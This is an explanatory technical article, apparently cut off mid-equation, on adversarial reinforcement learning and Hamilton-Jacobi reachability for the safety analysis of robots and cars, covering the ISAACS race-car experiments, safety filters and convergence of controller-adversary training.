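# Adversarial reinforcement learning for the safety analysis of high-dimensional autonomous systems, and its limits

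## Safety as a game against the worst disturbance

Adversarial reinforcement learning trains and tests automatic controllers against a second program designed to make them fail. Researchers apply it to walking robots, aircraft and self-driving cars, which must operate safely in conditions that nobody can fully list in advance, such as gusts of wind, patches of ice, faulty sensor readings and other drivers' mistakes. The safety side of the method comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works out exactly which situations still allow a machine to avoid failure whatever happens to it. Exact answers are practical to compute only for small systems. For larger ones, researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error, to get an approximate answer. This approximate search can miss the worst case, which makes the machine look safer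 than it is.

### States, disturbances and the safe set

The *state* x of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, and its *dimension* is the length of that list. A pole balanced on a cart has dimension four, because its state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed. At each step the controller picks a control u, such as a motor force. The system also receives a *disturbance* d, an input the controller does not choose, such as a push, a sensor error, an error in the engineer's model, or the action of another road user. The designer assumes in advance which disturbances can occur at one step, and the analysis covers only this *disturbance set*. The next state is f(x, u, d), where f stands for the physics.

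The *failure set* contains the states the system must never enter. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the exact method, uses the example of two aircraft in cruise. The failure set is every state in which they are within five miles of each other, and the second aircraft's steering is the disturbance. A *safety margin* g(x) assigns each state x a number that is negative exactly when x is in the failure set. For the aircraft, g(x) can be the distance between them minus five miles.

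The *safe set* is then the set of states from which a single controller can keep the system out of the failure set forever, against every allowed disturbance. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, call it crucial that "a single controller" comes before "every disturbance" in this definition. For example, a car may approach a pedestrian who will step left or right at the same instant that the car has to swerve. One controller avoids the collision if the pedestrian always steps left, and another avoids it if the pedestrian always steps right, so a good controller exists for every disturbance. But the car has only one controller, and no single controller handles both cases.

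To guarantee safety, the analysis also lets the disturbance depend on the control the system has just chosen. Real wind doesn't react to steering, but Bansal and colleagues explain that one of the allowed disturbances will happen to be the worst possible response to whatever the controller did, and the guarantee has to hold for that one too.

Whether the system ever fails is a yes-or-no question, which is awkward to compute with, so the game uses a numerical score instead. The *safety value* V(x) is the smallest safety margin over the whole future that the controller can guarantee from state x against the worst disturbances. The safe set consists of the states where V(x) is zero or more. Theoretical work from 2026, such as *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026), still uses the sign of the value to determine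 whether a state is safe.

The safety value obeys an equation named after Rufus Isaacs, who founded the theory of such pursuit games in the 1950s:

V(x) = max over u, min over d, of min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) }

The equation is easiest to read from the inside out. f(x, u, d) is the state one step later, and V of that state is the smallest margin the controller can guarantee from there on. The inner min compares this with the current margin, because a run's safety is measured by its smallest margin. "Min over d" means that the disturbance takes whatever value makes the result smallest, given u. "Max over u" means that the controller picks the action whose worst outcome has the largest margin. In a reach-avoid problem the system must also arrive at a target, so the equation includes a second margin l(x), which is zero or more exactly inside the target: V(x) = min{ g(x), max{ l(x), max over u,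 min over d, of V(f(x, u, d)) } }. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) states this equation with opposite signs and without the disturbance.

### A system with one number

Take a system whose state is a single number x and whose next state is

x′ = 2x + u + d

The control u lies between −1 and 1, the disturbance d lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and the system fails when |x| exceeds 2. Without control or disturbance, x doubles at every step, a little like a pole that falls faster the further it leans. The safety margin is 2 − |x|, cut off below at −1 to keep it bounded.

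Suppose x is positive and fairly large. The best control is −1 and the worst disturbance is +0.4, so the next state is 2x − 0.6, which is no larger than x exactly when x is at most 0.6. By symmetry, the safe set is |x| ≤ 0.6. Outside it, under the worst disturbance, the excess over 0.6 at least doubles at every step, whatever the control.

Now let the *adversary*, the policy trained to choose disturbances that lead to failure, be a poor one that only ever finds disturbances up to 0.2. The next state becomes 2x − 0.8, and the same reasoning puts the boundary at 0.8. Here is x = 0.7 under each adversary, with the best available control:

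| Step | State, d up to 0.4 | Margin | State, d up to 0.2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.2 (failure) | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The controller applies u = −1 at the first step in both columns, and only the disturbance differs. With the weak adversary, the state moves back towards zero and stays there, but with the full adversary it reaches failure in four steps. So 0.7 is a *false-safe state*, meaning that the analysis classifies it as safe although some allowed disturbance leads from it to failure. Every state between 0.6 and 0.8 is false-safe.

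State 0.7 has an estimated safety value of 1.3, the smallest margin in the weak adversary's column. It still does not look borderline, because an engineer who accepted only states with an estimated value above 1, to allow for error, would accept it.

Errors on the controller's side are less dangerous. If training produced a controller that never used more than 0.9 of its force, the computed safe set would shrink to |x| ≤ 0.5. The machine would avoid some states it could safely enter, but every state in the set would be safe. Hsu and colleagues draw the same contrast: a poor controller makes the analysis conservative, while a poor adversary can make a state look safe when failure from it is unavoidable.

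The error also grows with dimension. In one dimension, a quarter of the states that the weak analysis classifies as safe are false-safe. For a system made of five independent copies, which fails if any copy fails, the share rises to 76 percent.

### Why exact answers stop at about six dimensions

The classical way to solve the Isaacs equation is to store a value at every point of a grid over the states and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle. This works for any shape of failure set and nearly any physics, and the error vanishes as the grid gets finer. But the grid has to cover every combination of coordinates. With 40 points per axis, a five-dimensional system needs 40⁵ points, or about 10⁸, which is feasible. Hsu and colleagues stored 91 million values, taking 0.7 gigabytes, for the simulated race car of the next section. A four-legged robot can easily need 36 coordinates,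 and a grid of 40³⁶ points, about 10⁵⁸, is far too large to store.

Surveys, including *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024), put the practical limit at about six dimensions. Faster hardware has since improved the speed much more than the limit. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that handles a four-dimensional pursuit game with 31 points per axis in 16 milliseconds. That is fast enough to recompute the safe set while a robot is moving. At 51 points per axis, the solver takes 220 milliseconds, nearly seven times the 33 milliseconds available to a controller that acts 30 times a second. Weekly and Bayen write that "we only move the constants" and still recommend other tools above four dimensions.

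Each of those other tools has a limitation. Some split a large system into smaller ones, which works only if the system can be divided that way. Some compute the value at one state at a time without a grid, but for nonlinear dynamics they give only a conservative bound. Others train a neural network to satisfy the equation at sampled points, but the trained network is hard to certify. Most of the cases in the coming sections use a different approach that needs only a simulator.

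### Estimating the safety value by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that turns a state into an action, nowadays usually a neural network. The policy acts in a simulator and receives a score at each step, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Because an action can have consequences much later, many methods train two networks. The *actor* is the policy itself. The *critic* estimates the long-run score of a state and the actions taken in it, and training shifts the actor towards actions with high estimates. After each step, training also moves the critic's old estimate towards the score from that step plus the critic's estimate for the next state. Both networks generalize from the states visited in training instead of storing a value for every state, so the method doesn't need a grid, but its results also have no guarantee.

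Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up scores over time, and a sum is the wrong measure of safety. A run with safety margins of 2, 2, 2 and −0.2 has a larger total than one with margins of 1, 1, 1 and 1, but it ends in a crash.

The Isaacs equation can have more than one solution, which is a problem if the critic is trained on it directly. In the one-dimensional example, V(x) = −1 everywhere is a solution, because the margin is never below −1 and so both sides of the equation equal −1 at every state. If a critic started from this guess, which means that failure is unavoidable from every state, training would not change it because there would be no error to correct.

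Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, got around this with a discount factor γ, a number just below 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

γ can be interpreted as the probability that the run continues, in which case the original equation applies. Otherwise the run stops at once and only the present margin counts. This removes the false solution, because a comfortable present margin now always raises the value. Each update multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ, so all guesses converge on one answer, which approaches the true safety value as γ approaches 1. Fisac and colleagues checked the method against exact solutions on small problems and then learned safe sets for simulated systems of up to 18 dimensions.

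Too much discounting creates false-safe states even when the adversary is perfect. In the one-dimensional example with the disturbance included, the full adversary forces a failure from x = 0.61 in eight steps. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value of that state is +0.23, so it counts as safe. With γ = 0.99, the value is −0.84, so it counts as unsafe. Hsu and colleagues proved in 2021 that their discounted reach-avoid equation errs only on the cautious side, and noted that the 2019 safety equation has no such guarantee.

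Researchers still use and refine the discounted equation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *$\lambda$-Reachability*, point out that it needs γ below 1 for stable training but near 1 for accuracy, and that these requirements conflict. Each update also carries information about a failure back only one step. Their replacement looks ahead a random number of steps, takes the worst margin along the way, and only sometimes uses the critic's estimate for the remainder. On a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, it located the edge of the safe set better than the 2019 equation did. It evaluates one given controller under random disturbances, without a trained adversary.

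That gap was already present in the 2019 equation, which contains no d. In Ganai and colleagues' 2024 table of methods, every entry above ten dimensions either ignores disturbances or treats them as random. On paper, putting the adversary back only requires replacing "max over u" with "max over u, min over d". Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* that the two-player version still has a single solution. The proof does not settle whether two neural networks trained against each other reach that solution, a question discussed in the section on the pendulum, running robot and quadruped.

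### Training an opponent

Training the disturbance as a second network owes much to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017). The paper aims for robustness in general and starts from the idea that a simulator's mistakes act like extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot experiences something like a force at its feet opposing its motion. So a controller that can withstand well-chosen forces in simulation should also cope better with a world that differs from the simulator.

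The method trains two policies, a protagonist that does the job and an adversary whose reward is the protagonist's reward with the sign reversed. Training alternates between them, starting with the protagonist, and improves one for some rounds while the other stays fixed. The adversary can push only at places the designer selects, such as both feet of a two-legged walker, and only up to a set strength. The designer has to choose this strength carefully, because at zero the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and if the adversary is too strong, the protagonist fails whatever it does and has nothing to learn from.

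The tests used five simulated bodies with 4 to 17 dimensions. Without any disturbance, the best adversarially trained walker averaged a reward of 5,854, against 5,418 for the best one trained the ordinary way. Adversarial training also improved a running robot's reward, but made little difference for a hopping and a swimming robot. The larger benefit appeared when the researchers changed the mass or friction after training, where the ordinary policies lost much more of their reward. The pendulum's adversary learned to push in the direction of travel when the pole was upright and the cart was moving fast, so the cart had to speed up further to stay under the pole. The cart could have countered a push the other way more easily, by braking.

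These rewards are sums, mostly for moving forward, so the 2017 results measure performance under stress and do not show from which states failure can be avoided. *Taming the Adversary (2026)* reports that in this training scheme the adversary can learn faster than the protagonist, which leads to excessive disturbances and unstable training. It proposes scoring the protagonist's cost relative to the size of the disturbance that caused it.

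The usual alternative to an adversary is *domain randomization*, which means training under randomly drawn conditions. It takes less computation and is more stable, but it prepares a controller only for the average case. The one-dimensional example shows what it misses. Each run starts at x = 0.7 and uses the best control. If d is drawn uniformly between −0.4 and 0.4 at each step, the disturbances mostly cancel, and only one run in 288 fails. If each run instead keeps a single random d throughout, one in eight fails, while the full adversary makes every run fail.

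### Building, attacking and counting

Researchers use such adversaries for different purposes, and a result obtained for one purpose can mislead when read as if it served another.

The first is to build a safe controller. Training updates both policies, and the target is the safety value defined above, with the best control against the worst disturbance. The result is often a *fallback policy*, a controller trained only to keep the system safe. It backs up the *task policy*, which does the system's main job, and a *safety filter* decides at runtime whether to allow, change, or replace the task policy's action.

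An adversary can also attack a finished controller. The controller is then part of the physics, "max over u" drops out of the equation, and only the adversary trains. The most damaging disturbance policy against a particular controller is its *best response*. Li and colleagues use separate symbols for the value of one fixed controller and the best value any controller could achieve, and the two can differ greatly. In the one-dimensional system, a plausible controller is u = −x, capped at full force. Steady pushes of 0.4 move the state from x = 0 to 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.8 and then 3.0. This controller is safe nowhere, although the system has a safe set. Even when the attacking adversary is weak, any failure it finds is a real failure of the simulated system, but finding none is weaker evidence that the controller is safe.

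A worst-case analysis does not show how often a controller fails. Estimating that requires probabilities for the disturbances. Under the even random draws above, the system fails from x = 0.7 in about 0.35 percent of runs, while the worst-case analysis only marks that state as unsafe. An adversary can still help estimate the failure rate by steering simulations towards failures that would otherwise be too rare to observe, provided the researchers correct for the steering afterwards. The search for the most likely failure, used in the aircraft case, also relies on disturbance probabilities, but it looks for a failure, as an attack does, instead of estimating a rate. Both kinds of result are only as good as the assumed probabilities. If the pushes in the example all came from one side, spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the worst case would be unchanged, but the system would fail from x = 0.7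 about once in 14 runs instead of once in 288.

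## A simulated race car for which the exact answer is known

ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety) trains a controller and an adversary against each other to approximate the safety value. Hsu and colleagues published it in 2023 and tested it on a simulated race car with a five-dimensional state. Five dimensions are few enough to compute the exact safe set on a grid, so the researchers could count the states where the learned analysis was wrong. A walking robot's state has too many dimensions for this, so the car gives an unusually direct measure of how much a trained adversary misses.

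### The car and its disturbances

The car is 0.5 metres long and 0.2 metres wide. It drives along a straight road 1.2 metres wide, with five box-shaped obstacles in its way. Its state consists of two position coordinates, its speed v, its heading ψ and its steering angle δ, which change at these rates:

| State variable | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| Position along the road | v cos ψ + d₁ |
| Position across the road | v sin ψ + d₂ |
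| Speed v | a + d₃ |
| Heading ψ | (v / L) tan δ + d₄ |
| Steering angle δ | ω + d₅ |

The controller sets the acceleration a, up to 3.5 m/s² in either direction, and the rate ω at which the steering angle changes, up to 5 radians per second. The distance between the axles, L, is 0.5 metres. The adversary sets the five disturbances, each between −d_max and d_max. Both players choose again every tenth of a second. The safety margin is the smallest of three quantities: the distance to the road's edge, the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the angle the car can still turn before it points straight across the road.

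In the tests of safety filters described below, d_max was 0.1. A d₂ of that size moves the car sideways by only a centimetre in one step, but the disturbances also act on the heading and the steering, and their effects build up. For example, suppose a car is in the middle of the road, moving at 1 m/s with both controls at zero. If the adversary holds all five disturbances at 0.1, a front corner crosses the edge of the road after about 1.4 seconds.

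The exact solution, which Hsu and colleagues call the oracle, is the table of 91 million safety values mentioned earlier. It also gives the ideal controller and the worst disturbance for every state. Its accuracy is limited by the spacing of its grid. If all five axes have the same number of points, each has 39, or one every half-metre along the 20 metres of road. Some of the disagreements at the edge of the safe set may therefore come from the grid.

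The researchers compared those 91 million values with 69,634 network parameters, a reduction of more than a thousandfold. The parameter count exactly matches two copies of the critic, which algorithms of this type train side by side to avoid overestimates. Including the controller and adversary networks would add roughly 270,000 parameters, making the reduction for the whole method about 270-fold.

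### How the two policies train

Training begins with a controller that has learned to avoid failure without any disturbance, and an adversary that has learned to attack that one controller. The two then play against each other in simulated runs of 200 steps, or 20 seconds. At each step the program stores the state x, the control u, the disturbance d, the next state x′ and the next state's margin g′. Three networks learn from these records.

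The critic Q(x, u, d) estimates the safety value of the state that follows when the players choose u and d in state x. Training moves its estimate towards the target

y = (1 − γ) g′ + γ min{ g′, Q(x′, u′, d′) }

where u′ and d′ are the actions that the current controller and the current adversary would take in x′. This is the discounted equation from 2019 with a disturbance added. The two policies stand in for "max over u" and "min over d", which would be too expensive to compute at every update. The substitution also lets errors in. If the adversary network chooses a harmless d′ where a damaging one exists, the target is too high, and the critic learns to rate the state as safer than it is.

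The other two networks learn from the critic. Training adjusts the controller towards actions that raise Q and the adversary towards disturbances that lower it. Both policies choose partly at random so that they keep trying new actions, and they receive a bonus for randomness that shrinks as training goes on.

In the Isaacs equation, the disturbance can react to the control, but the ISAACS adversary network receives only the state. Hsu and colleagues instead gave the adversary an advantage through the training schedule. The critic and the adversary update at every training step, while the controller updates only every τ steps, so the adversary has time to learn a good response to the current controller before the controller changes. The successor algorithm *MAGICS* (2024) comes with a proof of local convergence, which the next section discusses.

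A controller trained only against the latest adversary can lose its ability to handle earlier ones. Suppose the adversary pushes the car left until the controller learns to keep right, then pushes right until the controller learns to keep left. Each change is an improvement against the current opponent, but the two can keep cycling through the same policies. To guard against this, ISAACS keeps a leaderboard of past policies for each side. From time to time, the current controller and adversary join their leaderboards and play several runs against every opponent on the other side. If a leaderboard exceeds its size limit, ISAACS removes the policy with the lowest win rate. Each training run then draws its adversary from the leaderboard, favoring those that win more often.

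The old opponents improve the controller because its updates use the disturbances they played. They help the critic less because its target always takes the next disturbance, d′, from the latest adversary. If that adversary is weak, the leaderboard can't correct the critic's estimates of future outcomes.

### Against random disturbances

For comparison, Hsu and colleagues trained one controller without disturbances and another with domain randomization, drawing disturbances uniformly from the same set. They ran each controller from 400 random starting states under increasing disturbance bounds. The safe rates of these two controllers fell quickly as the bound grew. The ISAACS controller's safe rate fell much less, and the version trained with the largest bound came close to the ideal controller.

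As in the one-dimensional example, random draws mostly cancel out. Over five seconds, a steady heading disturbance of 0.1 turns an uncorrected car by 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees. If the disturbance is drawn at random at each step, the typical turn is about 2 degrees. Training with random draws therefore hardly ever exposes the controller to a steady disturbance.

### Counting the errors

The oracle allows several different comparisons, and their error rates are shares of different groups of states:

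| What the researchers compared | Error | Rate | Share of which states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with the oracle | Critic rates an unsafe state as safe | 1.4% | Not stated |
| Critic with the oracle | Critic rates a safe state as unsafe | 20.4% | Not stated |
| Learned controller with the ideal controller, both facing the oracle's disturbance | Learned controller fails where the ideal one survives | 10.4% | Truly safe states |
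| Learned adversary with the oracle's disturbance, both facing the learned controller | Controller survives the learned adversary but not the oracle's disturbance | 12% | States where the learned controller fails against the oracle's disturbance |

The critic's 1.4% would, by the usual convention, be a share of the truly unsafe states, and its 20.4% a share of the truly safe ones. If both are instead shares of all states, the error rate within each group is higher than the figure given. Either way, the critic errs mostly by calling safe states unsafe.

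The critic's dangerous errors matter more than the 1.4% figure suggests because they lie along the edge of the safe set. A filter that relies on the critic lets the task policy continue until the estimated value reaches zero, so a task policy that favors speed will repeatedly drive the car to that edge, where the estimate is least reliable.

The 10.4% is a minimum, because the oracle's disturbance is the worst one for the ideal controller, and the learned controller may have other weaknesses. Suppose the ideal controller would pass an obstacle on the left, so the oracle's disturbance pushes the car right. If the learned controller tries to pass on the right, the push helps it. The worst disturbance for the learned controller would push left, and might cause failures from states that the test counted as survivable.

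A later study by some of the same researchers, *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), used a pendulum with only two state variables. The researchers froze each controller and computed the best response to it on a grid. They compared three safety filters, running each 20 times from near the edge of its own safe set, and no run failed. One filter passed even though it relied on a formula that is not valid for the pendulum's control limits, so a pass in this test is fairly weak evidence. The learned safe set, though, nearly matched the exact one.

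The 12% is the share of the controller's failures against the oracle that the learned adversary misses. Suppose 500 of 1,000 states are truly safe. The learned controller fails against the oracle's disturbance from 52 of the safe states and, we assume, from all 500 unsafe ones, for a total of 552. Against the learned adversary, it survives from about 66 of those 552. An engineer who tested only against the learned adversary would pass all 66 as safe, even with the right controller and the right physics in the simulation, because the learned adversary didn't find the disturbance that the oracle found.

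### Why only the adversary's weakness is dangerous

A state is safe if *some* controller can survive *every* allowed disturbance from there. Finding one such controller proves the state safe, even if it is a clumsy learned one. If the learned controller fails, the state may still be safe, so the check is at worst too cautious, as in the one-dimensional example.

Establishing safety against every disturbance is much harder. Even if the car survives a run against one adversary, a different disturbance could have made it fail. Training the adversary longer makes an unexpected failure less likely but can't rule it out. Hsu and colleagues therefore use the learned controller to make suggestions but leave the learned adversary out of the final check.

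The argument holds only if the controller used in the check is also the one that takes over in an emergency. A filter based on the critic doesn't meet this condition. The critic may be right that the ideal controller could keep the car safe from a given state, but the filter then hands the car to the learned controller, which loses from at least 10.4% of the truly safe states. So the learned controller's weakness is dangerous in a critic-based filter as well.

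### A rollout that covers every disturbance

Before each action of the task policy, the robust filter checks whether the car could still avoid failure after that action, whatever disturbances follow. The check has four stages.

1. **Reference path.** The program simulates the proposed action and then H further steps under the learned fallback policy, with all disturbances at zero. This gives a planned state x̄ and a planned control ū for each step.
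2. **Tracking controller.** The real car will drift off this path, so the program computes a rule for steering back to it, u = ū + K(x − x̄). The matrix K says how strongly to correct each kind of deviation. The program obtains a K for every step from a linear approximation of the dynamics around the path, using a standard method called the linear quadratic regulator.
3. **Reachable sets.** The program then works out the set R of all deviations that the disturbances could have produced by each step. Each set follows from the one before: R_next = A R ⊕ B D ⊕ E. The matrix A carries the old deviations forward, with the steering correction included. B D contains the effects of every disturbance in the disturbance set D. E is a box large enough to contain the error of the linear approximation. The symbol ⊕ means that every element of one set combines with every element of the other.
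4. **Verdict.** The program adds the car's outline to the reachable set around each planned state. The action passes if none of these enlarged sets touches the failure set and if no correction demands more than the controls can deliver.

If the action passes, the task policy keeps control. Otherwise, the filter uses the tracking controller from the last check that passed.

The one-dimensional system from the previous section, x′ = 2x + u + d with d up to 0.4 and failure beyond 2, shows what the tracking controller contributes. If the reference path stays at zero and no corrections are made, the deviation can reach 0.4 after one step, 1.2 after two and 2.8 after three, so the check fails. The correction u = −2x cancels the old deviation at each step, leaving only the newest disturbance. The deviation therefore never exceeds 0.4, and the correction never exceeds 0.8, which is within the limit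 of 1.

The robust check also rejects x = 0.7, the false-safe state in that system. Disturbances of 0.4 force a failure from that state within four steps, and the check's sets include those disturbances, so the sets must reach the failure set by then.

Hsu and colleagues proved a finite-horizon theorem for this filter. If the check passes for the fallback policy's own action in the starting state, the filter keeps the system out of the failure set for at least H + 1 steps under every allowed disturbance. The proof does not depend on how well the networks were trained. When a check passes, every set up to step H + 1 lies outside the failure set. After the first action, the real state is in the first set, because that set includes the effect of every allowed disturbance. If all later checks fail, the tracking controller keeps running, and by the same reasoning the state moves into the second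 set, then the third, and so on to the last. If a later check passes, there is a new path with new sets, and the count of H + 1 steps starts again.

### The filters compared

To compare filters, Hsu and colleagues gave the car a task policy that is unsafe on its own, attacked the car with the oracle's disturbance and recorded how often each filter prevented failure. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

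| Filter | When it overrides the task policy | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Estimated value below 0 | 94% |
| Critic with a threshold | Estimated value below 0.05 | 100% |
| Direct rollout | Learned controller fails in a simulated run against the learned adversary | 99% |
| Robust rollout, H = 50 | Some allowed disturbance might lead to failure | 100% |

The test used 395 starting states, so a safe rate of 99% means about four failures and 94% means about 24. The researchers chose states from which the task policy alone would fail and the learned fallback policy alone would survive. A filter that never let the task policy act would therefore have scored 100% too. The test shows whether a filter switches to the fallback policy in time, and the safe rate means little without the share of steps at which the filter intervened.

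On that second measure, the direct rollout did best among the learned filters, intervening about as rarely as the oracle's filter. The robust rollout intervened more often, at about the rate of the critic with a threshold. Hsu and colleagues call the robust rollout moderately conservative. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same result less favorably, reporting five times as many overrides as the exact filter.

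Part of this caution comes from committing to one path. Suppose the reference path passes an obstacle on the left. A strong push to the right might make it easy to pass on the right, and a controller that replanned would do so. The tracking controller must return to the original path, so the check counts the push as a threat. The reachable sets also widen where the path uses full steering or full braking, because the controller has no room left for corrections in that direction.

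The critic with a threshold gets the same perfect score without computing any sets. For distances, a threshold of 0.05 means a margin of five centimetres. But someone has to choose that number by hand. On the car, the researchers could see that zero was too low and 0.05 was enough because they could test against the oracle's disturbance. For a larger system that disturbance is unknown, so they would have to choose the threshold using whatever failures a trained adversary happened to find.

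Evidence also suggests that the plain critic filter gets worse as systems grow. Oh and colleagues tested this kind of filter on a simulated four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state, under attack by a trained adversary. The robot stayed safe in 38% of 50 runs with the filter and 16% without one. They attribute the failures to errors in the networks, made worse by waiting until the last moment to intervene. Their own filter also relies on learned networks, but it limits how much of the remaining safety value each action can use up. With that filter, the robot stayed safe in all 50 runs. The robot, disturbances and task all differ from the car's, so the drop from 94% on the car to 38% on the robot can't be attributed to dimension alone.

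### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem applies to the model f and the disturbance set D, both of which come from the designer. They were correct in the experiment because the simulated car followed the same equations as the check. A real car would deviate from those equations, for instance by skidding, which they leave out. At 2 m/s, a skid at three degrees to the heading moves the car sideways at 0.105 m/s, which exceeds a disturbance bound of 0.1. The filter also needs the full state at every step and the derivatives of the dynamics for its linear approximation. More recent methods still depend on D. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) notes that this family of methods learns the disturbance policy but still prescribes the range of disturbances in advance, and it proposes estimating that range from data.

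The experiment's treatment of the linear approximation is weaker, because it departs from the theorem. The theorem requires the box E to contain the whole approximation error. Hsu and colleagues instead enlarged the disturbance bound by 5% in every dimension, which for a bound of 0.1 leaves 0.005 for the error. Around a path that runs straight down the road, the linear approximation treats forward speed as v, although it is actually v cos ψ, where ψ is the heading error. At 1 m/s, a heading error of 0.1 radians, about six degrees, changes the forward speed by 0.005 m/s, which uses up the entire allowance. An uncorrected heading disturbance can produce that heading error in one second. The tracking controller may well keep deviations smaller, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. The 100% in the table is therefore an experimental result, and the theorem's guarantee applies only to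 a version of the filter that computes E properly.

A check with a short horizon can approve an action that leads to unavoidable failure just beyond the last step it examines. In the one-dimensional example, a two-step check can pass x = 0.7 because failure takes four steps. The theorem still holds there but doesn't help. On the car, the robust filter reached 100% with a horizon of 50 steps, or five seconds. If no new check passes within that time, the plain learned policy takes control without any guarantee.

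The guarantee extends indefinitely only if the reachable sets end inside a region where a known controller can keep the system safe forever. Standing still, the obvious candidate for a car, fails in this model because the disturbance can push a parked car sideways at 0.1 m/s and a car that isn't rolling can't steer against it. Finding such a region is a separate problem, which newer work tends to assume is solved. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several fallback policies in parallel and picks among those that stay safe over a limited horizon, but its safety result still assumes certified backup policies.

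The last limit is dimension, which is also the reason for using learning. Hsu and colleagues did not test the robust filter beyond five dimensions. The sets themselves need not take much computation or memory. The filter stores them as zonotopes, shapes described by a centre and a list of directions, and combines two zonotopes by joining their lists. With five disturbances per step, the list for the car grows to about 250 directions over 50 steps, which is still much smaller than a grid.

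Keeping the sets tight becomes harder. A legged robot's dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground, and a linear approximation around one planned path gives little information about what happens if the foot lands early or misses. The box E must then be large, which enlarges the sets until the filter forbids most useful motion. In their trials on a four-legged robot, Hsu and colleagues instead used a filter based on the learned value, which has no guarantee. Nguyen and colleagues later gave up reachable sets too, and went back to simulating a single match between the learned controller and the learned adversary.

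The training half of ISAACS has scaled to much larger systems than the robust check has. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the successor algorithm for a two-robot game in which each policy receives 62 numbers and the actions have 12 dimensions. No exact answer is available for a game of that size, so nobody can measure its equivalent of the 12% figure.

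## Pendulum, running robot and quadruped: training a controller and its adversary together

The race car's controller and adversary trained against each other successfully, but ISAACS does not guarantee that such training converges, because each network's training target changes whenever the other network does. The leaderboard of past opponents reduces the risk of endless cycling but does not eliminate it.

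### Why two learners can circle

In the simplest case, each player controls one number. The controller chooses p and the adversary chooses q. The score is J = pq, which the controller tries to raise and the adversary tries to lower. The only balanced outcome is p = q = 0, where neither player gains by moving alone. At every step, each player moves a little in the direction that helps it, given the other's current number:

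p′ = p + 0.1 q

q′ = q − 0.1 p

Suppose they start at p = 1 and q = 0. Because p is positive, the adversary lowers q below zero. The controller does better with a smaller p when q is negative, so it lowers p until p is negative too. The adversary then raises q, and once q is positive the controller raises p. The pair circles the balance point but drifts outward, because each step multiplies p² + q² by 1.01. A full lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further from the balance point. If the players take turns, so that the adversary responds to the new p, the drift stops but the circling continues.

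*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) runs this game with both numbers limited to between −1 and 1. The numbers never settled, although their averages over time approached zero. They did settle when the controller trained against all the adversary's past choices instead of only the latest one.

### What "local minimax" means

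In the safety game the adversary responds to the controller, so a solution has to account for that response. An example is the score J = p² − 5pq + q², taken with the signs reversed from *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019). The adversary's best response to p is q = 2.5p, which makes the score −5.25p², so the controller does best at p = 0. If the adversary instead stayed at q = 0, the score would be p², and the controller would gain by moving p away from zero.

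Jin and colleagues call such a point *local minimax* if no small change by the adversary lowers the score and no small change by the controller raises it once the adversary has adjusted slightly in response. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) interprets this as a very limited kind of robustness, in which the player who moves first guards only against infinitesimal changes by the other.

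Ordinary training can miss even this point, because the controller follows a slope that ignores the adversary's response. If both players take steps of 0.01 in this example, each lap increases the distance from the solution by 15%. If the adversary's steps are twice as large, each lap cuts that distance by more than half. Fiez and Ratliff (2020) proved in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that, for every strict local minimax point, there is a finite ratio of the adversary's learning rate to the controller's above which training that starts nearby settles there. Other points where both slopes are zero become unstable above some ratio, so training doesn't get stuck at them.

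"Strict" means, among other things, that any small change by the adversary makes the score measurably worse for it. The game J = pq fails this condition, and speeding up the adversary only makes the pair spiral outwards faster. The required ratio also depends on the curvature at the solution, which is unknown until training has found the solution, so in practice the ratio has to be chosen by trial and error.

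### Critic first, adversary last

*MAGICS* (short for Minimax Actors Guided by Implicit Critic Stackelberg) applies this result to reinforcement learning. It treats training as a three-player game in which the critic leads, the controller follows, and the adversary moves last, as in the Isaacs equation. The order between the controller and the adversary comes only from their learning rates. The adversary learns faster, which serves the same purpose as updating the controller less often does in ISAACS.

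The critic's position as leader requires a change to its update rule. Suppose the critic raises its estimate for a certain fast swing of a pendulum. The controller will then swing that way more often, the adversary will change its pushes in response, and the critic's error will change as a result. An ordinary update ignores these consequences and treats both policies as fixed. MAGICS includes them by using the total derivative of the critic's error L:

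dL/dω = ∂L/∂ω + (dθ/dω) ∂L/∂θ + (dψ/dω) ∂L/∂ψ

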